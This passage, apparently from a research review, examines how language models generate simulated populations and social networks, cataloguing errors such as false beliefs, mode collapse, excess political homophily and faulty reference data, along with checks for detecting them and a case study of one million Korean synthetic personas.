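Both experiments concern personalities or types of model, not age, education or country, which a demographic tree controls. The researchers also chose the mixes deliberately. No published experiment appears to have taken a population skewed by a hallucination, let its members interact, and compared the outcome with that of a correct population. The claim that a hallucination about a topic can change the outcome of an interacting simulation is therefore an inference. The inference is strong for simulations near a tipping point, but nobody has measured how large the effect usually is.

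Modellers made similar inferences before they used language models. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) warns that errors in a synthetic population will spread into forecasts of transport demand. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) tests populations built from 2013 data against each year up to 2021 and finds that they represent later years less well. It concludes the same about simulations that use such populations, but does not measure their results.

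### Who connects with whom

Simulations in which people interact also need a social network, and a language model can get the network wrong even when the population is right. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, using 50 personas sampled from real US demographics. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo act as each persona in turn and choose friends from the rest, and repeated this to produce 30 networks for each version of the prompt.

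When the model was given only the other personas' attributes, ties between Democrats and Republicans were 82% rarer than they would be if people ignored party. When it was also given who was already friends with whom, they were 66% rarer. Among real Twitter users they were 47% rarer, and even that may be too high for ordinary people, because the data came from users who followed politicians. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no ties between the parties.

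Party still dominated when Chang and colleagues shuffled the attributes so that party no longer correlated with race or religion. Asking the model to invent interests for each persona did not help either, because the interests were political stereotypes. The model listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

A 20-point error in the party shares would divide a network like Twitter's less than the model's excessive tendency to choose friends from the same party would. If two parties are equally large, half of all random ties cross party lines. If a model believes that the split is 70 to 30, the proportion falls to 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, which is 16% fewer cross-party ties. The excess homophily that Chang and colleagues found would remove 36% to 66% of the cross-party ties in such a network. They warn that this excess could lead to unrealistic polarization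 and wrong conclusions, but they did not simulate any discussions on their networks.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, let agents interact on a simulated platform similar to Twitter, where they could repost messages, share news and follow one another. They based the agents' 500 personas on respondents to a survey of American voters. They then removed political statements from the personas without changing anything else about the people or the platform.

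When agents had their full personas, almost none followed a member of the other party. Many more cross-party ties formed when the researchers removed the statement of each agent's party identity and the lists of people and groups it loved or hated. When they also removed the agents' past votes, leaving their ideology, demographics and views on the country's main problems, the share of cross-party ties came close to the 21.5% in a real Twitter network of American legislators. Deleting the same statements only from the public profiles that other agents saw made little difference.

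No version of the personas matched all the real-world benchmarks. The version with the most realistic cross-party ties for Democrats made the agents' feelings about the two parties less polarized than those of the people they represented. But the same people on the same platform produced either an almost completely divided network or a fairly mixed one, depending on a few sentences in their descriptions. So a divided network doesn't by itself show that a simulation has the wrong people in it.

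## How can a false belief be told apart from other causes of a skewed population?

Suppose a survey shows that 30% of an online community's members have degrees, and a simulation of the community goes wrong. Any of six faults could be responsible. The basic test compares the share of graduates the model gives when asked directly, the share among the people it generates, and the share in the survey.

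| Cause | Share the model states | Share it generates | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 70% | 70% | Other sources support the survey |
| Correct belief that generation does not follow | 30% | 45% | The error can favour any group |
| Mode collapse | 30% | 2% | Nearly everyone is in the largest group |
| Attributes combined as if unrelated | 30% | 30% | The share of highly paid graduates is wrong |
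| Wrong behaviour within groups | 30% | 30% | Simulated graduates answer unlike real ones |
| Faulty reference | 70% | 70% | Other sources contradict the survey |

If the share of graduates the model states matches the share it generates but not the survey's, either the model or the survey is wrong, and only further evidence can show which. If the stated share matches the survey but the generated share doesn't, the fault is in generation, and giving the model better information won't help. If all three agree, the share of graduates is right, but the graduates' incomes or opinions may still be wrong.

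The table leaves out two patterns. If all three figures differ, the model probably has a false belief and also fails to follow it, so correcting the belief may leave much of the error in place. If only the stated share is wrong, two errors may have cancelled out, or the simulated people may reflect a source other than the belief, such as survey records. In either case, the simulated population may not be accurate on another topic.

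The share a model states and the share in its simulated population can agree without matching exactly, because samples vary by chance. In a random sample of 200 people, a true share of 30% will usually appear as somewhere between 24% and 36%. The stated share can also change with the wording of the question, so a wrong share that recurs across several wordings, each in a fresh conversation, is better evidence of a false belief than a single wrong answer. *HalluWorld* (2026), a hallucination benchmark set in artificial worlds, measures only stated beliefs, and a model's internal representations may hold more than it states.

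HAG's software builds the population from the stated shares, so the first two figures match almost automatically. The generated share therefore has to come from a separate run in which the model writes people directly. Chen and colleagues included this comparison, and Gemini's Bluesky populations were far from the reference with both methods. If Gemini's background knowledge had been right and it had only failed to follow it when writing people, the HAG populations should have been close to the reference. A false belief or a faulty reference is therefore more likely, though the scores don't show whether Gemini made the same mistakes with both methods.

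### A model that knew the right figure

Zhou, Yu and colleagues compared all three figures for GPT-3.5 in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (2024). They told the model to draw 200 random people at a time from the 2020 American population. The results hardly changed across three prompts, including one that cast the model as an expert in random sampling.

| | Generated (range over three prompts) | Census |
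|---|---|---|
| White | 38.5% to 44% | 58% |
| Black | 21% to 22.5% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 18% to 20% | 19% |
| Asian | 14% to 17% | 6% |
| Other | 1.5% to 3% | 5% |

Zhou and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 for the proportions ten times. It consistently put the Black share between 12.1% and 12.4%, which is correct, so a false belief can't explain why it generated nearly twice as many Black people as it should have. Mode collapse can't explain this either, because it would have produced too many White people, not too few. When they repeated the sampling with GPT-4, it did about as well or worse and left many values missing.

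They don't establish why this happened. When they compared ten batches of generated people, the share of women was the same in every batch, whereas random draws would have varied. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have been writing lists that looked suitably mixed rather than sampling a population.

Later models have large errors too, but not always the same ones. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The share of Black workers in these profiles averaged 9 percentage points below official labour statistics, whereas GPT-3.5 had made the Black share of the whole population too high. The models were given different tasks in the two studies, so this isn't good evidence that the direction of the error has changed over time.

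In their worker profiles, DeepSeek and Mistral gave everyone in the typical occupation the same gender, which is mode collapse. Gemini's profiles had a different fault. Its workers were about as racially varied as real ones, but in the wrong proportions.

The collapse sometimes went towards the real minority. Women are 23% of American chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women. Perhaps the models believe that most chefs are women, or perhaps their developers overcorrected when training them to avoid stereotypes. Van der Linden and colleagues did not ask the models for the real proportions, so their data can't show which explanation is right. *The Personality Trap* lacks this check too. In that study, GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 35% of its people Asian. It seems unlikely that either model would give such figures if asked about the general public.

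### Too many typical answers

A model that always produces the mode, the most common value in a distribution, loses the rest of the distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 requests. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its answers, but it gave only the likelier one.

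Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, would not fix this. Jang and colleagues calculate that restoring a 70/30 split could require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2. They link the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released a version from every stage, the average TVD from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after it.

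GPT-4o could describe the 70/30 split correctly, but the prompt had given it the numbers. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and the model had to supply the proportions itself. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different personas, the average total variation distance (TVD) from the real answers was 0.46. When it stated the distribution in one reply, the TVD was 0.22. Stating the distribution was still more accurate when Jang and colleagues matched the personas to the survey's respondents, so the wrong mix of personas did not cause the gap.

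These figures also show that two faults can occur together. GPT-4o's stated beliefs were substantially wrong, with a TVD of 0.22 from the truth, and its simulated answers did not follow those beliefs. The simulated answers were 0.46 from the truth, so by the triangle inequality they were at least 0.24 from the stated ones.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had earlier found a smaller gap. They asked five models either to state how a group would answer a question or to write out 30 answers in a row. The written answers had a TVD 9% to 44% higher than the stated estimates, depending on the model. Some of this gap was unavoidable, since even 30 perfectly random answers would be off by 0.115 on average.

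The gap may have been smaller because a model writing a list can balance each answer against the earlier ones. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each sample came from a separate request. This suggests checking for mode collapse by having the model write people both in one list and one at a time, and seeing whether the list is more varied. The list may be too tidy to count as a random sample, as GPT-3.5's batches were, but a big difference between the two methods can't come from the model's beliefs alone.

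Özkan measured how much answers collapse onto one option when simulated people answer independently. The experiment simulated groups of 40 characters based on real Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, and each character chose one of several reactions to a scenario. On average, 69% of them chose the most popular reaction. When the model instead stated the whole distribution in one reply, it gave the most popular reaction 36%. Özkan counted a run as collapsed if the gap was more than 15 points, and 85% of the runs met that criterion. The collapse was worst where one option looked like the sensible choice.

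Özkan's remedy is to ask the model for the whole distribution once per scenario, however many people are simulated. Software then assigns each person an answer that suits their profile, so that the totals match that distribution. On survey questions, though, asking for the distribution made answers too varied. Their standard deviation rose from roughly half the real value to about 1.3 times it, and a further correction brought it down to 1.11 times.

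The remedy also makes the simulation depend entirely on the stated distribution being right. Özkan compared the simulated people with the model's statement, not with real people's choices, so the experiment shows that the two differ but not whether the statement is accurate. HAG's tree applies much the same remedy to demographics and has the same weakness.

### Wrong combinations and wrong answers

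Researchers can easily recognize software that combines attributes as if they were unrelated, as HAG-Flat does, because the share of every combination equals the product of the separate shares, apart from rounding. They can then ask the model what proportion of graduates have high incomes. If the model answers correctly, the software discarded a relationship that the model could have supplied. If the model answers incorrectly, it also has a false belief about how education and income are related.

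Wrong behaviour is easiest to isolate when the simulated people are copies of real ones. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 questions on behalf of European Social Survey respondents, 685 from each of 30 countries. The models received a description of each respondent, so false beliefs about who lives in each country could not affect the results.

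When the simulation used only the respondents' sex and age, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was about zero (−0.03 for the median question). Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding education, income, politics and other details did not consistently improve it.

Within each country, simulated answers barely correlated with the real answers of the people they represented. The median correlation never exceeded 0.028, while a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. The language models were applying one assumption about the country to everyone in it. That assumption could also be a false belief, but about what people think rather than who they are. Wang's experiments don't show whether it comes from knowledge of surveys or from national stereotypes.

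A misread answer scale can look like a false belief. In Wang's results, one model ranked the countries roughly backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, which made the model seem ignorant of which countries were tolerant. However, 10 of the 11 questions had scales that ran the opposite way from what the wording suggested, and the prompt gave only the numbers, so the model may have misread the scales rather than misjudged the countries.

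Wang then labelled the ends of the scales in words. Naming the country had previously made the rankings worse on questions with reversed scales, but with the labels it improved them on 8 of the 10 such questions in the main comparison. The model's beliefs about the countries were roughly right, but it had been misreading the scale.

### When the reference is at fault

The reference data that a simulated population is compared with can be wrong because they are out of date, count the wrong people or use different categories. Wrong reference data can also hide an error in the simulated population. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 got the average age of Americans right. But the people in the samples they print are all between 18 and 70, while the census median they give, 38.8 years, includes children. Adults alone have a higher median age, so a simulated population of adults with a median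 near 38.8 is too young.

In van der Linden and colleagues' study, the White share of the simulated workers was 31 points too low on average, but some of that gap must come from how people were labelled. The official labour statistics can count one person as both White and Hispanic, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers. If a model describes someone only as Hispanic, the White share falls even when the person is realistic. The average errors for the four groups (−31, −9, +17 and +12) add up to −11, but they would add up to roughly zero if each person had exactly one label in both sources.

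The best check is a second source that doesn't depend on the first. Agreement among several models is weaker evidence because they learn from similar text. Van der Linden and colleagues tested four models from American, Chinese and French companies, and all four overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by about 48 percentage points. A researcher who trusted their agreement would have concluded that the official statistics were wrong.

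### Is "hallucination" the right word?

Researchers disagree about what to call errors like these. Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a false picture of the world, which covers a false share in a demographic tree but not GPT-3.5's surplus of Black Americans.

This usage helps mainly by identifying missing or false information as the thing to fix. Liu and colleagues defend it against the view that hallucination is mainly a problem of overconfidence. They imagine an agent that has no information about a web page's "Submit" button. Its uncertainty may be appropriate, but it still can't submit the form. Similarly, a model that lacks information about who uses a Bluesky feed can avoid a false claim by expressing uncertainty, but it can't build the population.

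The formal definition would also cover a model that had learned the correct population share but generated the wrong one. Comparing the share a model gives when asked directly with the share in its simulated population helps separate the two cases, but it can't fully reveal what the model "believes".

"Bias" is a reasonable term for errors that consistently run in the same direction. Van der Linden and colleagues use it because models from different companies distorted the same groups in similar ways, which they attribute to shared causes in how developers build models. "Hallucination" can sound like an isolated slip that anyone could correct by looking up a fact. "Bias" also draws attention to who is left out, and a drop of 9 points removes Black workers almost entirely from many occupations.

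The word can also be used when nobody knows the cause, so it doesn't distinguish a false belief from a failure to follow a true one. It fits the Gemini case poorly if the errors came from one model's misunderstanding of a few topics.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, prefer the term "miscalibration", meaning a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. For any failure, they ask what distribution the model produces and what distribution it should match. They can then treat confident false claims, failure to sample from a given distribution and loss of variety as types of the same problem. This suits proportions well, because we can measure how wrong a share is without deciding when the error becomes a hallucination. Hu and colleagues offer the scheme as a way to diagnose failures and don't claim that miscalibration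 is the only root cause.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee true beliefs, as Kalai and Vempala proved for rare facts. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong about 30% of the claims in which it has 70% confidence.

For a demographic tree, "hallucination" is the most useful of the three words, because the tree consists of explicit claims that a reference can contradict. It also requires the most evidence, because using it is a claim about where the error came from. Justifying that claim means comparing the shares the model stated with a sound reference. A developer who wrongly blames hallucination might waste effort connecting the model to a search engine, which would not have helped GPT-3.5 because it could already state the census figure.

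## What can be checked when no reliable population data exist?

For most topics, researchers have no survey to compare with a model's stated and generated shares. They can still check whether the model has understood the topic, whether its answers are consistent with each other and with those of other models, and whether the simulation's conclusion depends on doubtful answers. These checks can reveal errors but can't confirm that a share is correct.

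| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the topic is | A mistaken topic | Wrong shares for the right topic | Apparently not on simulated populations |
| Compare several models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that the models share | Question answering, simulated patients |
| Compare related answers | Contradictions | Errors that fit together | Probability problems, true-or-false claims |
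| Repeat and reword | Unstable guesses | Stable false beliefs | Question answering, simulated voters and patients |
| Vary the doubtful shares | Whether an error would matter | Whether there is an error | Apparently not on demographic trees |

### Ask the model what the topic is

To check how the model understands a topic, the researcher gives it the exact topic text from the simulation in a new conversation and asks what the topic is, who takes part and what a typical post looks like. Someone then reads about 20 randomly chosen posts to see whether they fit the description. HAG has no such step. The prompt Chen and colleagues use to have the model choose attributes contains only a short topic text in quotation marks, and the model never has to explain how it understood that text.

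Reading 20 randomly chosen posts is enough to expose a mistaken topic. Suppose the model describes GreenSky as a lender. Even if only a fifth of the feed's posts were about loans, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 1% (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). It also helps to ask what else the name could mean, because a model may use one meaning of an ambiguous name without mentioning the others.

If the model has misunderstood, the researcher should add a correct description to every prompt and state it as a fact. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models new information about everyday scenes, either as something the model had learned or after the words "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, probabilities moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in the expected direction with the "Someone said that" wording.

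Even with a correct description, the model's shares can still be wrong, as in the earlier example of the beekeepers' ages.

### Compare several models

In HAG, the model generates the attributes and their values, so two models may produce trees that can't be compared directly. The researcher can reuse the attributes and categories from one tree and prompt other models only for the shares. The total variation distance (TVD) between two models' shares at each fork then shows where they differ. Multiplying it by the share of the population on that branch shows which differences affect the most people. The top two levels of a full tree take only six requests per model, so they are a practical place to start.

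If one model puts graduates at 30% of a community and another at 70%, the TVD between their estimates is 0.40. At least one of them must be off by 20 points or more, because no true share is closer than 20 points to both. Comparing models this way would probably have flagged Gemini-2.5-Pro's Bluesky populations before anyone built a reference, because the other three models' scores were much closer to one another.

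Agreement between models is much weaker evidence, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

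The overlap can be larger on specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Averaging several models' trees could likewise give a worse result than using the best tree alone, but without a reference nobody knows which tree is best.

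Models also share errors about demographics. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that three models agreed on people's race in 87.2% of records from North Carolina, but their average accuracy was 78.4%. So in at least 8.8% of records, the models agreed on the wrong label.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

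both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 4%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and found average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. In this example, those correlations would raise the shared error rate to 9.8% and 8.2%. The rate they actually measured was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, and a different way of reading the verdicts showed no improvement from pairing models of different families.

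Adding more models doesn't remove the problem either. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models from 21 providers attempted 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted less than half that rate.

The closest test on a simulated population is Keough (2026), *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*. Four models filled in a depression questionnaire as people from 120 demographic groups. In every group with a usable benchmark, the average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high, on a 24-point scale where the real averages are about 2 to 4. Demographics explained 70.3% of the variation in average scores and the choice of model only 1.5%, so a researcher comparing the models' overall averages would have seen little cause for concern. These errors are in the simulated people's answers, but van der Linden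 and colleagues found a similar shared error in the mix of people, specifically in the Hispanic share of housekeepers.

### Compare answers that should fit together

In the invented online community, the model estimates that 70% of members have degrees, and that 60% of graduates and 20% of other members have high incomes. Its tree therefore implies that 48% of members have high incomes. Suppose the researcher asks for that share directly in a separate conversation, and the model gives 35%. At least one of its four estimates must be wrong.

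If the income shares within each group are right, a population with 35% high earners would have only 37.5% graduates (0.375 × 0.60 + 0.625 × 0.20 = 0.35), so the 70% figure for graduates may be wrong. The error could also be in the direct answer of 35%.

The researcher can also reverse the order of the attributes. Suppose the model again says that 35% of members have high incomes, and adds that 80% of high earners and 60% of other members have degrees. The two trees then give different populations:

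| | Education first, per 100 | Income first, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, high income | 42 | 28 |
| Degree, lower income | 28 | 39 |
| No degree, high income | 6 | 7 |
| No degree, lower income | 24 | 26 |

The TVD between them is 0.14, so at least one tree is off by 0.07 or more. Reversing the order is a stricter test than asking for a total, because two trees can agree on every total and still combine the attributes differently. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) defines both tests for models that make predictions from tables of data. According to *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025), order also affects how well a language model trained on population records learns which attributes depend on one another.

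*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured how often such contradictions occur in seven recent models. In one type of problem, the model saw a news source's track record and estimated the probability that a new report was true. In separate conversations, it estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful and if it was careless. The first estimate should equal the probability that the others imply. The average gap across problem types was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the 13-point gap in the example would be unusually large. However, the models were given the relevant records, and they might be less consistent when they rely on memory.

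In all seven models, larger gaps between the two answers correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Which answer was worse depended on the model. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was usually further from the truth, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the combined figure had the larger average error. DeepSeek's errors came mainly from its estimates of the hidden cause, which correspond to the shares at the top of a demographic tree. A researcher who finds a contradiction therefore can't assume that either the tree or the direct answer is more accurate.

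False answers can also be consistent with each other. If the model had answered that 48% of members have high incomes, it would have passed the test even though its figure for graduates was more than twice the true number. Gorbett and colleagues measured how much a similar test misses by giving models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Even a researcher who knows no arithmetic can tell that a model that accepts both is wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that these contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the questions.

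Checking attributes two at a time can also miss inconsistencies. As *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, answers can be consistent in every pair without any single population fitting all of them. Suppose a model's answers imply that half of a community's members are graduates, half are parents and half live in cities, and that nobody belongs to two of these groups. Any two of the groups could make up the whole community without overlapping, but all three would require 150% of its members.

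### Repeat and reword the questions

A model that is guessing may answer the same question differently each time. In a self-consistency check, the researcher repeats a question in new conversations and records how often the most common answer appears. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), such checks rest on the assumption that factual knowledge stays the same from one answer to the next while hallucinated content varies. The paper's two examples are SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, and MetaQA, which changes the question in controlled ways.

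Semantic entropy refines the idea by grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that different wordings of one answer don't count as disagreement. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose seven of ten answers describe GreenSky as an environmental feed and three describe it as a lender. The entropy is 0.88 bits, which suggests that the model is unsure. If all ten describe a lender, the entropy is zero and the check gives no warning. For a percentage, such as the share of graduates, the researcher can look at the spread of the answers instead.

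Repeating a question is uninformative at HAG's temperature setting of 0, because the model's answers hardly vary. Keough repeated some of the depression questionnaires at this setting. With GPT-4o-mini, simulated patients moved between severity categories much less often than at a higher temperature, but in most groups the model kept returning the same total. With GLM-4.7, the lower temperature made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues tested repeatability only for the reference personas, not for the shares in the trees.

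Rewording a question should include reordering any listed categories. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that part of a model's apparent confidence on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency. GLM's contradictions mostly depended on the wording, so averaging across wordings would reduce them, but many of Gemini's persisted.

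A stable false belief passes all these checks. In Ding's study, 53 people each ran models 50 times per question on difficult science and maths problems. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. More consistent answers were still somewhat more likely to be right for every model and prompt Ding tested. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that errors a model repeats every time do not become rarer as models get larger, and that all four types of detection method it tested struggle to detect them. But these errors often differ between models, which is a reason to compare several models as well as repeating each question.

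Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested whether repeated queries make simulated electorates more accurate. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B predict individual votes from the profiles of real respondents in three American presidential elections. About 85% of the predictions were right, but the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. Asking several times and taking the majority answer did not reduce these errors, because the models made the same mistakes in every run.

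### Does a stated share reveal what the model believes?

All these checks treat the model's stated numbers as evidence of its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tested this assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), using 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked it to make a decision or accept a bet.

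Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which all 16 answers in a case depend on one hidden number, the degree of belief. For the most capable language models, this number predicted the answers well. A single stated probability achieved more than 90% of that predictive performance, so asking directly was nearly as good as inferring the belief from all the other answers. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

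This supports asking a capable model directly for the population shares it assumes. However, the experiments concerned decisions about single events, and a model that states the right proportions can still generate the wrong mix of people, as GPT-3.5 did with the census. The experiments also tested whether the models' answers followed from one belief, not whether that belief was true.

A researcher who repeats a question but reuses the model's earlier reasoning will underestimate how much the answers vary. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half the variation between stated probabilities for the same case came from the reasoning that the model wrote before answering.

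Estimates that a model gives in a single reply are not independent, although asking for them together may take less computation. In an example from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a model asked for five weighted estimates gave values from 0.5% to 5%. Their weighted average was 1.925%, close to the model's direct answer of 2%. Across many tasks, asking for several estimates did not consistently improve accuracy. Asking the model to weight them raised three measures of error by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points compared with asking for estimates alone.

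If a model answers 0% or 100% too often, asking it for several estimates may still help. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, asking for five weighted estimates made these extreme answers less common in all 15 set-ups. But the questions had no correct numerical answers, so the experiment can't show whether the more moderate answers were better.

### Vary the doubtful shares

The remaining check accepts that a share may be wrong and tests whether the error would change the conclusion. In the invented community, 70% of high earners and 40% of everyone else support the proposal. If g is the share of members with degrees, then

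high earners = 0.60 × g + 0.20 × (1 − g) = 0.20 + 0.40 × g

support = 0.40 + 0.30 × (0.20 + 0.40 × g) = 0.46 + 0.12 × g

Support passes 50% once g, the share of graduates, exceeds one third, so the researcher only needs to know whether the share is above or below that threshold. The simulation can't predict the vote if the share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. But if the researcher has good reason to think that graduates are a majority, the simulation can predict that the proposal will pass.

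The threshold depends on the model's other beliefs, so the researcher should vary those too:

| Graduates with high incomes | Share of graduates above which the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 70% | 27% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 40% | 67% |

The model's estimate of 70% graduates is above every threshold in the table. A researcher who trusted that figure and varied only the incomes would wrongly conclude that the result was safe.

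The range to test should start from the spread of answers across different models and wordings rather than from the model's own margins of error, which Hobor and colleagues found to be far too narrow. The true share may still lie outside that spread if the models make the same error.

Varying every share in a large tree one by one isn't practical. For a poll, the researcher can instead use the earlier limit on bias, the population's TVD multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest group responses. The simulated result of 54.4% is 4.4 points above the threshold for passing, and support ranges from 40% to 70% across groups. An error in the mix of people could therefore reverse the result only if the TVD were at least 4.4 / 30 ≈ 0.15, meaning that about 15 of every 100 simulated people belonged in other groups. A poll that could be reversed only by a TVD of at least 0.60 would be much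 less vulnerable to this kind of error.

To see how a simulated poll's results change with each group's share of the population, the researcher can reweight the answers already collected. If the simulated people influence one another, however, the researcher has to rebuild the population and rerun the simulation for each set of shares.

Chen and colleagues varied the depth and attributes of HAG's trees, but not the shares. Qi and colleagues removed attributes from their voters' profiles, and the effects were hard to predict. Leaving out education reduced the largest error among education groups by 64% for Claude, but leaving out race raised the average error among racial groups by more than 40%. Without the real votes, Qi and colleagues would have seen that the results depended on these attributes but not which version was more accurate.

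Researchers also can't test the effect of people missing from a tree by changing the shares within it. They have to add the missing group by hand, for example by giving 10% of the population to a country that the model omitted, and supply that group's answers.

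## What can be checked and corrected against real population data?

If researchers have figures for the real population, they can measure how wrong a simulated one is and often correct it. The result depends on which figures they use, which attributes they compare, and what they want to learn from the simulation.

### One million Korean personas

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) checks Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a collection of one million invented Korean adults that NVIDIA released in April 2026. NVIDIA used a statistical model seeded with official data to set each person's sex, age and province, and used a language model only to write the descriptions. Errors in sex, age or province therefore aren't hallucinations, but the same check would work on a population planned by a world knowledge model.

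Song and Hong sorted the personas into 204 cells, one for each combination of two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces. They compared each cell's share of the personas with its share of the population in South Korea's register of residents for April 2026. The total variation distance (TVD) was 0.0181, so the share of any group made up of these cells is off by at most 1.81 percentage points.

Song and Hong judged this distance against two benchmarks. The first is a population with the correct totals for sex, age and province, but with the three combined as if they were unrelated. Its TVD from the official figures was 0.0520. The second is sampling noise. They drew one million people at random from the official distribution 10,000 times and found an average TVD of 0.0051, so even a perfect generator would usually be about that far off.

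The personas' distance is 3.5 times the noise, so chance can't explain it. Song and Hong raked the personas to the official totals before comparing them with the 0.0520 benchmark, because the benchmark has the correct totals and the unraked personas don't. Raking reduced their TVD to 0.0073, a seventh of the benchmark, so the personas preserve most of the relationship between sex, age and province.

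Song and Hong also converted the distance into an equivalent survey size. A random survey of n people has a margin of error of at most 0.98/√n at 95% confidence, and setting this equal to 0.0181 gives about 2,900 people. A million personas can therefore be as far off as the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. This conversion is fairly generous, since matching the distance to a survey's standard error instead gives about 760 people. The standard error was also the basis for converting the invented community's 4.8-point bias into a sample of 108.

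### Which official figures?

The result changed a great deal when Song and Hong used other official figures:

| Official figures | TVD from the personas | Survey with the same margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Register of residents, April 2026 | 0.0181 | 2,900 |
| Register of residents, January 2025 | 0.0075 | 17,000 |
| 2024 census, including foreign residents | 0.0142 | 4,800 |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.0056 | 30,000 |
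| 2025 census, Korean nationals only | 0.0139 | 5,000 |

Part of the reason is that South Korea is ageing. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the personas, the same share as in the register for January 2025, compared with 16.3% in the register for April 2026. The personas therefore seem to describe the country as it was about a year earlier. Comparing them only with the April figures could wrongly suggest that the generator underrepresents old people. The register itself changed by a TVD of 0.0160 between those two dates.

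The sources also count different people. The register includes Koreans who live abroad and excludes foreigners, while the census counts people who live in the country. In the 2024 figures, excluding foreign residents changes the census distribution by 0.0131, more than twice the personas' distance from the closest source.

Song and Hong recommend choosing the reference that describes the population the simulation is meant to represent, which for a Korean election poll is the register. Choosing the source with the lowest TVD would make the simulation look more accurate than it is. It also wouldn't show which data NVIDIA used, because the real source may not be among those tested.

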